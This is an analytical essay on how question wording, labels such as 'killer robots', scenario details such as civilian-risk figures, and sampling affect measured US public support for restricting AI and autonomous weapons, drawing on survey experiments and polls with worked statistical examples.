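# How question wording shapes measured public support for restricting AI

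## What a poll on restricting AI measures

In spring 2025, Gallup found that 48% of U.S. adults opposed the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, while 39% supported it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, 53% supported U.S. development and 32% opposed it (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*).

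American pollsters now publish questions about artificial intelligence (AI) almost every month, and most of the answers lean towards restriction. Majorities say that AI is developing too fast, that companies should meet safety standards and that humans should have a part in decisions to kill. The size of these majorities depends on the question as well as on the public's views. To separate the two, researchers run survey experiments, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question or text so that they can attribute differences in the answers to the version.

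### Five things that polls run together

A headline to the effect that Americans want limits on AI could rest on any of these:

- How worried people are. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The question asked them for no decision.
- Whether they approve of a use. In 2018 Brookings, a Washington research institute, asked internet users about developing AI technologies for warfare. Thirty percent were in favour, 39% were not and 32% were unsure.
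- Which of two systems they prefer, say a drone with a remote pilot or one that picks its own targets. Someone who prefers the piloted drone may object to both, or accept both.
- Whether they support a rule. In the 2025 Gallup survey 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even at the price of slower development, as Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Gallup did not ask which rules.
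- Whether they support a ban. Researchers at the University of Maryland had respondents read arguments on both sides, after which 74% wanted the US to work for a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

A single poll can find different levels of concern about AI, support for safety standards and support for stopping development. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. But when respondents had four options for the pace of development, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 43% were concerned about it but did not choose to stop.

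Questions about AI weapons show a similar pattern. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a release from a technology-policy think tank, reports that 71% agree that the US should research and develop AI-controlled weapons, to understand them and to defend against enemies who might use them, even if it never deploys any. It also reports that 21% support developing and deploying them, 49% would research but not deploy them, and 13% oppose any research. These results are consistent, because the 21% and 49% add up to 70%, almost exactly the share who agreed with the statement. A newspaper could truthfully report either that seven in ten Americans back work on AI weapons or that one in five support deploying them.

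### Human in, on and out of the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. This is close to the Pentagon's definition, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes. The Service also notes that international forums have no agreed definition.

Military writers sort weapons by the operator's role in the "loop" of choosing a target and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only the target the operator chose. With a human on the loop, the weapon can choose and attack targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it, as with some warships' missile defences. With the human out of the loop, nobody needs to do anything after activation. The Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" only for this last category.

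In 2021 the general in charge of Army Futures Command said he thought US policy required a human in any decision to use lethal force against a person, but it did not. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the Pentagon's directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, a phrase that appeared nowhere in the policy. The terms were still disputed in July 2026, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap.

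Poll respondents have much less information than a general does. Gallup asked about "AI-enabled" autonomous weapons, ITIF about "AI-controlled" ones, and Brookings about AI technologies for warfare. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by what the operator does, not by how advanced the technology is, so software that suggests targets to an officer is military AI but not an autonomous weapon. Respondents who picture that software are in effect answering a different question from those who picture a drone finding and attacking targets on its own.

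### How a survey experiment works

The researcher recruits respondents as for any survey, and a computer randomly assigns each of them to a version of the question. One group gets the baseline question, which briefly describes the issue without a scenario, argument or performance data. Another group gets the same question with one change, which may be a vignette, a short invented scenario that respondents read before answering. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party, knowledge of AI and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the difference in versions is the cause. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz stresses that any other bias in the wording is the same for both groups. Large pollsters are already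 set up to run such experiments. The questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025), which covers AI, randomly assigns each respondent to Form 1 or Form 2.

Gallup's pair of weapons questions seems to have worked differently. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes opinions among the same 3,128 adults shifting between the questions. A person who has just answered no may take a second question as an invitation to reconsider.

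Comparing polls by two firms gives even weaker evidence of a wording effect. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restraints on AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI "until safety is proven". A year later, 30% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll chose the nearest option, stopping until someone can evaluate safety. Support may have been lower because respondents could also choose the milder option of slowing down. But the polls also differed in year, sample and preceding questions, and nobody can tell from the two percentages how much each difference contributed.

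Agreement between polling firms is no easier to interpret. In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% said "about the right pace", 2% said "too slowly" and 16% were "not sure", according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). By October, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The "too fast" share hardly changed, but the combined share answering "about right" or "too slow" rose from 21% to 35%. Opinion may really have changed, or unsure people may have ended up in those two groups, since the October poll reported no "not sure" group. An experiment that offered "not sure" to only half of the respondents would show which explanation is right.

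Chance still matters in an experiment, and more than most readers of polls expect. Suppose 500 people answer one version and 500 another, and support for a ban is 55% in one group and 50% in the other. The standard error of a share p among n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), and for the difference between two separate groups one adds the squares:

√(0.55 × 0.45/500 + 0.50 × 0.50/500) ≈ 0.0315

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 6 points. The 5-point effect could therefore be anything from −1 to +11, so the study cannot distinguish it from no effect. Each group alone has a margin of about 4.4 points, and comparing the 5-point gap with that figure would wrongly make it look statistically significant. The study also doesn't show that wording makes no difference. If the true effect were 5 points, an experiment of this size would miss it about two times in three, and detecting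 it four times in five would take roughly 1,560 people per version. Experiments with many versions need large samples. Splitting 2,000 respondents across eight versions leaves 250 for each, with a margin of almost 9 points on the difference between any two.

### How a question moves answers

The smallest change to a question's wording is a new label for the same thing, such as "killer robot" for "autonomous weapon". A researcher can also add information, as Horowitz did by telling some respondents that autonomous weapons were more effective than other weapons and others that they were not.

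Adding a purpose is riskier, because the purpose alone may determine how people answer. Millar and Moon, in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, imagine a poll on whether the government should develop "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. Anyone with a view on terrorism can answer without knowing what a phased cyclotron is. Millar and Moon also worry that mentioning terrorists or soldiers in danger makes respondents angry. They cite an experiment in which people who had watched a bully beat up a teenager recommended harsher punishment for someone else's negligence. They would rather ask about the technology itself, but they admit that without a decent description, people fall back on the *Terminator* films.

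Arguments sway respondents more than facts do when a question presents only one side. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, began a question on government surveillance with "Some experts warn", and 76% of respondents said they were very or somewhat concerned. In the summer of 2025, the survey firm Verasight described a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks as something "some experts have proposed"; 67% favoured it and 17% were not sure (*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*). In January 2024, Verasight had given respondents a reason to speed AI up and a reason to slow it down; 47% sided with slowing, 24% with speeding up and 29% with neither (*More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*). The two-sided question is fairer, but the 20-point gap between 67% and 47% does not measure the bias of the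 one-sided question, because the dates and proposals also differ.

Question order matters because questions about rogue AI leave those dangers fresh in respondents' minds when they answer the next ones. Pollsters can vary the order. In a February 2026 survey, AP-NORC (2026), the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, shuffled the items within a set of questions and gave half the sample the answer options in reverse order.

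The agree/disagree format introduces acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* adapted for Americans a European survey statement that robots and AI "require careful management". Few people would dispute this, and an overwhelming majority agreed. Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* reports that 75% agree that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. A pollster could find out how much of the 75% is acquiescence by giving half of the respondents the opposite statement and counting how many agree with that.

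The answer options also affect the results. A forced choice, which requires respondents to pick a listed option and offers no neutral answer, can create a majority. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked what the US government should do if an AI company refuses to let it use the company's technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Forty-one percent would negotiate limits, 16% would ban the company from doing business in the country, 12% would compel it to comply, and 31% were not sure. If "not sure" were removed and those respondents split like the others, support for negotiating limits would rise to about 60%.

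### Rewording the facts or adding to them

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how an issue is presented. Its meaning depends on whether the versions contain the same facts. Survey researchers have long known that fewer people will "forbid" something than will decline to "allow" it, though the two have the same practical effect. An opinion that changes with the verb is not very firm. But someone who opposes autonomous weapons and changes sides after reading that they would kill fewer bystanders has responded to a reason, and it would be odd to call the first answer the real one. When the added fact is disputed or invented for the vignette, the experiment measures what people would think if they believed it.

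Charli Carpenter, a political scientist whose early survey found widespread opposition to autonomous weapons, prefers "clean" questions, with room for people to explain their answers in their own words. Horowitz grants that these capture an instinctive reaction, but objects that hardly any question is clean, because a person who dislikes all weapons will oppose an autonomous one for being a weapon, and the poll will count that as opposition to autonomy. Once an issue reaches politics, governments and campaigners supply the context whether or not the pollster does. This last point seems decisive for anyone who wants to know how opinion would stand up to a public argument.

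### Nonattitudes

The political scientist Philip Converse proposed that some people's survey answers change because they have no opinion to begin with. In "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), he drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, many people switched sides between interviews in no discernible pattern, while the national totals barely changed. Answers on whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business fitted a model in which a minority held a fixed view and everyone else answered at random. An answer made up on the spot by someone with no prior opinion is called a nonattitude.

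John Zaller revised this picture in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people hold a jumble of half-formed and conflicting considerations, many picked up from politicians and the press. They base their answers on whichever of these come to mind first, and the wording of a question affects which do.

New technologies are a hard case on either theory. People have had little time to form a view, and few party leaders have told people like them what to think, so they draw much of their answer from the question itself. In April 2025, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) asked Americans how much they know about AI, and 12% answered a great deal, 35% a good amount, 34% just some and 17% hardly anything. In Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), 68% call themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable, up from 60% a year earlier. But a person can learn a lot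 about chatbots without thinking about military targeting, and Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), who surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, write that researchers still know little about how people think about military AI.

Steady poll totals do not show that individuals hold a view. In February and in October, nearly the same share of Americans said AI was moving too fast, but Converse's totals were also steady, even though many of his respondents changed their answers between interviews. To learn whether individuals hold a view, a researcher has to interview the same people again, or vary the question and see whose answers change.

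### Who answers

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being selected. For a July 2026 survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had live interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers. Gallup recruits a standing panel by randomly selecting phone numbers and postal addresses, then surveys its members online.

Weighted online panels are made up of volunteers. YouGov (2026) picks respondents from its opt-in panel to match a random sample of people in a large census survey. Other firms give more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, was weighted by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and whether respondents passed attention checks. Weighting reduces precision. AIPI reports a margin of error of 4.2 points for 1,007 likely voters, the same as for a simple random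 sample of about 540. The margin covers only chance, not the possibility that people who join survey panels differ from their neighbours in ways that no weight corrects, such as being more at ease with computers.

A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to reach, often students or people who do small paid tasks online, so it is a poor guide to how many Americans support a ban. This is less of a problem for an experiment, because random assignment still makes the groups comparable with each other. But the experiment measures the effect only on those people, and a group that follows technology closely may react less to an explanation of what "autonomous" means. Horowitz, who used a convenience sample, notes that his baseline question produced much the same opposition as Carpenter's survey, and argues that this justifies more confidence in the experiment. The match is good evidence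 that his respondents' baseline opposition was typical, but Carpenter's survey did not vary the context, so it provides no evidence on whether context changed their views by a typical amount.

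## Whether the name changes the answer: "killer robots", "autonomous weapons" and "AI"

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, launched in April 2013. Before the launch, Gregory McNeal had complained in *Forbes* that Human Rights Watch was using "scare tactics" and that the killer-robots meme was central to its campaign. If he was right, the frightening name might explain much of the public opposition to these weapons. Carpenter replied on the international affairs blog Duck of Minerva that the charge makes sense only if people fear the weapons more under that name. She had just run a survey experiment to test this.

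### Carpenter's 2013 experiment

YouGov surveyed 1,000 American adults between 10 and 12 May 2013, about a month after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched. It asked all of them for their view on letting machines make targeting decisions. Half read a version in dry military terms about weapons, and the other half read about "lethal robots", a phrase that makes the machines sound like soldiers. In a second question, about the effort to get a ban, half read the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" and half read about a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons.

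Across all versions, 55% opposed the weapons, including nearly 40% of the sample who strongly opposed them. Another 26% favoured them, only 10% strongly, and 18% were not sure, as Carpenter reported in a separate post on Duck of Minerva. Fifty-three percent supported the ban campaign. The labels made almost no difference to either answer, and any differences were within the survey's margin of error, which her university's press release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), gives as 3.6 points.

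That margin applies to a percentage of all 1,000 respondents. The margin for the difference between the two halves is twice as large, about 7 points. The experiment had a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of about 10 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

If "lethal robots" raised opposition by 10 points, which is near the top of the range consistent with the result, opposition would have been about 50% with the military wording and 60% with the robots. Opponents would have comfortably outnumbered supporters either way, so the name did not create the opposition. The ban question is closer, and the same 10-point difference would turn 53% support into 48% under one name and 58% under the other. The name would then determine whether the campaign could claim a majority.

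Both versions also told respondents that machines would make the targeting decisions. The experiment therefore measures what a scary name adds to that description. The name may have a larger effect in a headline, where readers see it alone. Carpenter thinks it did affect press coverage, and she gathered from conversations with campaigners that this had always been its main purpose.

The average effect could also be near zero because "killer robots" alarmed some respondents and made others take the issue less seriously, so the two effects cancelled out. One reader of Carpenter's post worried that the name sounds like a comic book and makes the danger easy to belittle, and Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test that possibility too.

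### Science fiction fans

In a 2018 paper in *International Studies Quarterly*, which they summarise on the political science site Good Authority, Kevin Young and Carpenter looked for one group that might react more than the rest. They asked 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered them afterwards. If thinking about the *Terminator* turns people against the weapons, the first half should have been more hostile. Young and Carpenter found no significant difference between the two halves, and again no effect of the label.

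They did find that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and that this group reacted more strongly when the film questions came first. The link with viewing habits is only a correlation, since those habits weren't randomly assigned. The question order was randomized, but the result depends on a small group of devoted fans and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

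The label result may not be a true replication either. Young and Carpenter describe the 2013 finding as an exploratory analysis and their own as the same finding with statistical controls added, so it is safer to count the two as one test. Their best additional evidence is that few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words.

### Swapping "AI" for "robots"

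In a 2019 report for the research centre GovAI, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested a similar change of wording outside the military setting. They randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to read the statement about careful management with the term "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots". Average agreement was lowest for "robots", but only by 0.09 of a scale point. If the terms were interchangeable, differences as large as those they found would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

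This is weak evidence that the terms are interchangeable in a question about restrictions. About 82% of Americans agreed with the statement and 6% disagreed, so there was little room for a different term to raise agreement. A question about banning something would be a harder test because people divide more evenly on it.

### When respondents have only the word

In research on software that makes decisions about people, the term used for the software has affected participants' answers. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, mostly with people in Britain. In the first, 397 participants each saw one of ten terms, with no description of what the system did, and rated the system's properties. The term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 11% of the variation in how complex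 it seemed. Participants rated "artificial intelligence" as more capable than "automated system" and less controllable than "computer program".

In the second experiment, 622 people read a vignette in which either a human manager or a system assigned maintenance work to an employee or evaluated his performance. The researchers changed only the name of the decision-maker. People rated the decision fairer when an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" made it than when "artificial intelligence" did. They also trusted both of these, and a "robot", more than "artificial intelligence", which suggests that "robot" is not necessarily the more frightening word.

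The effects were inconsistent, however. The term did not change ratings of procedural justice, which came from seven questions instead of one. In the first experiment, it also did not affect whether people thought the system or a human would do better at tasks such as diagnosing illness. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any system for evaluating Chris and the worst for assigning his work. Each of the 14 combinations of decision-maker and task had only about 44 participants, so the ranking of particular words is much less certain than the general finding that words can matter.

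*The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to that general finding. In two preregistered studies (the researchers published their plans before collecting the data), participants consistently preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot". But the two words may bring different products to mind, so participants may have been choosing partly between products, not just names.

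Langer and colleagues suggest that people rely on the term when a study gives them little other information. If so, the term should matter less when people read a long description. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They gave Americans seven or eight pages about AI, edited into two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how large language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about topics such as losing control of AI and whether AI is good for society. The humanlike language made little or no difference to their answers.

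Another 97 people read articles on the catastrophic dangers of AI, one of which compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Their views on AI shifted substantially in one sitting, so fixed views do not explain why the humanlike wording had no effect. Hou and colleagues caution that years of reading about machines that "think" might still have an effect, which no experiment of this length could detect.

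### One word, several pictures

People who read the same word may have different things in mind. Zhang and Dafoe showed respondents ten applications and asked which of them use one of four technologies, randomly naming AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. For nine of the ten applications, including drones that need no human controller, the share of respondents who ticked the item depended on the term. A number of people asked about "robotics" did not tick even the items containing the word "robots", which Zhang and Dafoe attributed to inattention.

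People are also unsure what AI can do. The Future of Life Institute tested voters' knowledge of current AI capabilities with 16 items. Twenty-four percent got at least 12 right, 61% got 8 to 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. If these were yes-or-no items, someone guessing at random would average 8.

This could help explain why polls on AI sometimes seem to contradict each other. In 2025 Ipsos asked Americans whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", and 42% thought the benefits were greater while 41% thought the opposite. That year Pew asked how people felt about AI, and 50% were more concerned than excited, while 10% were more excited than concerned. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the newsletter Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 American adults in October 2025 and had an AI interviewer ask them what they were picturing.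 Most had tools like ChatGPT in mind. Others thought of search engines, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic.

The interviews also showed whose interests people were weighing:

| What respondents considered | Share of sample | Benefits outweigh drawbacks | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on individuals only | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% |

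Chance cannot explain a gap this large, even with only about 180 people in the smaller group. But Second Raven goes too far in concluding that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. The interviewer asked for reasons after people had answered, and someone who already disliked AI may have cited job losses and surveillance to justify that view. It would help to randomly assign half the sample to think about their own use of AI and half to think about society before asking the question. Second Raven's overall result was 50% to 20%, much more positive than the near-tie Ipsos got with the same words. Differences in what people pictured can explain the difference between the surveys only if the two samples pictured different things.

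Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with probability samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. The Ipsos question asked whether AI is good or bad for society, so it doesn't show what people would now say about products and services. Roser also notes that Pew's 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition. Concern outnumbered excitement by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Most of that rise is probably real, but Roser's comparison doesn't include a side-by-side test of the old and new wordings.

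Pollsters can narrow the range of things respondents imagine by describing AI to them. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) introduced it as technology that lets computers do tasks humans typically do, "such as creating text, images, and making decisions". This probably makes answers easier to compare but also steers people towards chatbots. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a survey whose questions referred variously to "robots/AIs", "AI systems", "LLMs" and "chatbots", so a difference between the answers to two questions could come from the terms as well as the topics.

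### When a label matters

A label seems to matter most when respondents have to rely on it to understand what is being described, and when changing it changes what they think the question is about. Carpenter's respondents already knew that machines would be choosing targets, so the word "killer" added little. If a poll uses the term "AI-enabled weapons" without explaining who picks the target, respondents have much less information, and Carpenter's result doesn't show that they would give the same answer if the weapons had another name.

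In September 2026 President Trump made "super intelligence" the US executive branch's term for AI. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the change as part of an effort to counter the public backlash. YouGov found that week that 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term, while 9% preferred "super intelligence". This does not show how the new term would affect a policy poll, because people can dislike a name and still give the same answer about regulation. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor, expects the new term to backfire because "super" sounds more worrying than "artificial", according to eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026).

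The term "superintelligence" already meant a machine that goes beyond human intelligence, and people do react differently to more powerful machines. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents supported developing "high-level machine intelligence" less than developing AI, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, but they were judging a more capable technology rather than a new name for the same one. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That question also described a more capable technology, though some respondents may now take such a question to be about chatbots.

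No published experiment appears to have compared the two terms directly. A good one would test each term with and without a definition, making four versions of the question. If the definition influences answers more than the name does, the gap in support between the terms should shrink when respondents get a definition. A pollster would need more than 6,000 respondents across the four versions to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point gap among those given no definition, and considerably more to tell whether the definition reduced it.

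## Autonomous weapons: how details in the scenario change support

Carpenter's respondents knew that machines would choose the targets, but not who would use the machines, against whom, or how often the machines would hit the wrong people. Researchers have since added such details to their questions one at a time, and some of these details shift answers far more than any label has.

### Troops, effectiveness and rivals

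An experiment Horowitz published in *Research & Politics* in 2016 began with a version of Carpenter's question. Among respondents given no context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Other respondents read that the weapons would protect US troops, or that they were more effective than other weapons. Support rose significantly when Horowitz made the weapons look more necessary.

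How much such a rise matters depends on where opinion starts. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 29 points in Carpenter's survey, but by only 10 in Horowitz's convenience sample. If 5% of respondents had switched from opposing to supporting, the two sides would have tied in Horowitz's sample, but opponents would still have led by 19 points in Carpenter's.

Rivals' actions also affected support. In a talk covered in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms "go away" when adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology. The student reporter also wrote that, according to Horowitz, a cost-benefit framing raised support even among people who learned that the weapons were less effective than human forces, but this is probably a misunderstanding. By Horowitz's account, some respondents in 2016 read that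 the weapons were no more effective than others, but none read that they were less effective.

Carpenter objected that this made the experiment one-sided. Horowitz answered that her survey had already established opposition, so the informative test was whether favorable information about the weapons could weaken it. He strongly suspected that unfavorable information would increase opposition, but left that for later research. His design is a fair test of whether opposition is conditional, but it cannot show where opinion would settle after people heard both sides.

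Support also changes over time, even when questions include no scenario. *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies* reports that in American surveys, the share somewhat or very supportive of autonomous weapons fell from 40.7% in 2018 to 31% in 2020. Support for AI in cyber defence fell by about as much, from 57.6% to 47.3%, so the cause was probably not specific to weapons. A ten-point gap between polls from different years can therefore arise without any difference in scenario.

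### A choice between two drones

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tested the detail that mattered most, the risk of killing civilians by mistake. They surveyed 999 American adults between 7 and 9 June 2022 through Prolific, a website where volunteers take part in paid studies. Quotas balanced the sample by gender and party, but 63% of respondents had a university degree, compared with 48% of Americans.

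All respondents read that the United States had joined a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force had intelligence about a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander was choosing between two drones. One was remote-controlled by a human pilot who would choose what to hit, while the other was autonomous and used a computer program to make that choice "without further human input" once someone had activated it. Either drone would keep the UN troops out of danger, but civilians might die if the pilot or the program mistook them for insurgents.

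The control version ended there. The other four cited data from previous operations on the risk of such mistakes. In two, the risk was the same for both drones, and one of these added that officers in the chain of command would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. In the other two, the risk was higher for the piloted drone, modestly in one and substantially in the other. The researchers deliberately kept the stated risks low, because a strike likely to kill civilians might seem indiscriminate whichever drone carried it out. They took some guidance from Bureau of Investigative Journalism data, which suggest that about one in eight people killed in US drone strikes was a civilian.

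Participants then said which drone the commander should use. Those who answered "neither" still had to pick one, so the main results come from a forced choice.

| Stated risk of hitting civilians | Participants | Chose the autonomous drone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated (control) | 216 | 16 | 7% |
| Equal | 202 | 28 | 14% |
| Equal, with accountable officers | 189 | 31 | 16% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | 188 | 117 | 62% |
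| Much higher for the piloted drone | 204 | 137 | 67% |

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka give most of these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. In the control group 16 people chose the autonomous drone and 200 the piloted one, so the odds were 16/200 = 0.08. With equal risk the odds were 28/174 ≈ 0.161, and dividing the second figure by the first gives the published ratio of 2.01. Between equal risk and a modest advantage the ratio is 10.24. That does not mean that ten times as many people chose the autonomous drone. Its share grew about four and a half times, from 14% to 62%. (The counts in the table follow from the published group sizes, the odds ratios and the 7% for the control group. No other whole numbers fit.)

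The first step, from no information to equal risk, adds about 6.5 points, with a margin of error of 5.9. This effect is no longer statistically significant when the researchers weight the sample or leave out people who could not recall the stated risk. The modest advantage then adds 48 points, with a margin of about 8, which is far too large to be explained by sampling error. Widening the advantage adds another 5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

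The last step does not show that respondents ignored the size of the advantage. Someone who always prefers the drone less likely to kill civilians will switch as soon as there is any difference, so a larger difference cannot change their answer. A third of respondents kept the human pilot even when that meant a much higher risk to civilians. They either valued something above accuracy or did not believe the figures.

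In the control group, 7% chose the autonomous drone, far below the 38% who supported autonomous weapons in Horowitz's baseline. The samples differ, but so do the alternatives. Horowitz's respondents could either support the weapons or oppose them. The commander in the Nigeria scenario already had a drone that could do the same job with a human choosing the target, so respondents had little reason to choose the autonomous one. Respondents who opposed the strike also had to choose one of the drones, so the 93% who chose the piloted drone include some who would have preferred no strike.

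### What people assume when nobody gives them a figure

A separate group of 300 Americans read the control version and estimated the risks themselves. On average, they put the chance of misidentifying a target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. They then chose between the drones, and those who thought the autonomous one was safer were more likely to pick it.

Each percentage point in the autonomous drone's favour multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.036. Closing the average gap of 18 points would therefore multiply the odds by 1.036¹⁸, or about 1.9. This is close to the doubling in the main experiment when participants learned that the risks were equal. The match is encouraging, but the 1.9 comes from a correlation across different people. Besides removing the perceived gap between the drones, the equal-risk version probably also made both seem much more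 accurate than people had imagined.

Fear of error doesn't fully explain the objection to autonomous weapons. If it did, respondents should have split about evenly when the risks were equal, but 86% chose the pilot. People in the smaller survey who guessed that the risks were roughly equal also leaned toward the pilot. Yet a modest gain in accuracy won over about half of all respondents to the autonomous weapon. The simplest explanation is that most people have a fairly weak preference for a human decision, which determines their choice when the risks are equal but gives way when the autonomous weapon would save civilian lives.

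The reasons people wrote down don't quite fit this. Most of those in the control group who preferred the piloted drone mentioned mistakes. One wrote, "I don't believe AI is advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet." A smaller number objected on principle ("Humans have compassion, computers don't"). Yet removing the difference in error changed few minds. Carpenter prefers to rely on such explanations, but by themselves they would have given a misleading idea of what equal accuracy would do.

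### Accountable officers and human dignity

Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a machine's mistakes. Telling participants that officers would be accountable raised the share favoring the autonomous drone from 14% to 16%, which is indistinguishable from no change. A larger survey of 1,037 people repeated this comparison and again found no detectable effect.

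In that second survey, once the problem was pointed out, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, and 55% said the same of moral responsibility. But these beliefs did not predict which drone people preferred, and only 8 of the 216 people in the control group had raised responsibility themselves.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because the sentence about accountable officers did not change how people rated the two drones on accountability. If respondents did not believe that someone would answer for the autonomous drone's mistakes, their choices don't show what they would choose if they did. A stronger assurance, such as a named officer facing a court martial, might have convinced them.

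The researchers could not test dignity by changing the scenario, because no version of the autonomous drone could decide to kill and treat its target with more dignity. Instead, a month after the experiment, they asked 836 of the participants how far they agreed that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. They also described an autonomous execution device for prisons and asked whether it would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. They averaged each person's three answers into a score from 1 to 6.

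People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This link disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample, and it was not significant among participants who had read that the autonomous drone was more accurate. One of the three items also nearly restates the choice, since believing that only humans should kill humans implies rejecting the autonomous drone.

When researchers asked directly, 71% of respondents saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a piloted drone and being killed by an autonomous one. No participant used the word "dignity" when explaining a choice. Still, 41% thought being killed by the autonomous drone was less ethical, and they were more likely to prefer the piloted one. Many respondents seem to have a moral objection to machines deciding to kill, but they do not think of it in terms of dignity, as philosophers and campaigners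 do.

### Four countries and two kinds of enemy

A weakness of the Nigerian scenario is that Boko Haram is a very unsympathetic enemy, so Americans may have been approving of attacking this enemy more than of the weapon. To address this, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China (*Mind over Metal*, 2026). They varied the information about targeting risks, as before, and also whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

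The enemy's identity made no significant difference to support, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from Peace Research Center Prague, which Smetana heads. Information about risk affected support similarly in all four countries, though respondents in China were more supportive overall than those in the other three.

This makes the 2023 result much more credible, because a shift that appears in four countries with different armies, alliances and news media is unlikely to be peculiar to American volunteers on one website. The Chinese result also shows that the level of support is distinct from its sensitivity to facts, since a public can start out more favourable and still respond to error rates as the others do. It is less clear why support starts higher in China. Respondents may be confident in the country's technology, or reluctant to criticise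 a military programme in a survey.

### When another country builds them first

In a 2025 survey, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technological competition, added a detail about other countries. Brookings had asked a similar pair of questions in 2018, first whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare, and then whether they should be developed "if we know adversaries already are developing them".

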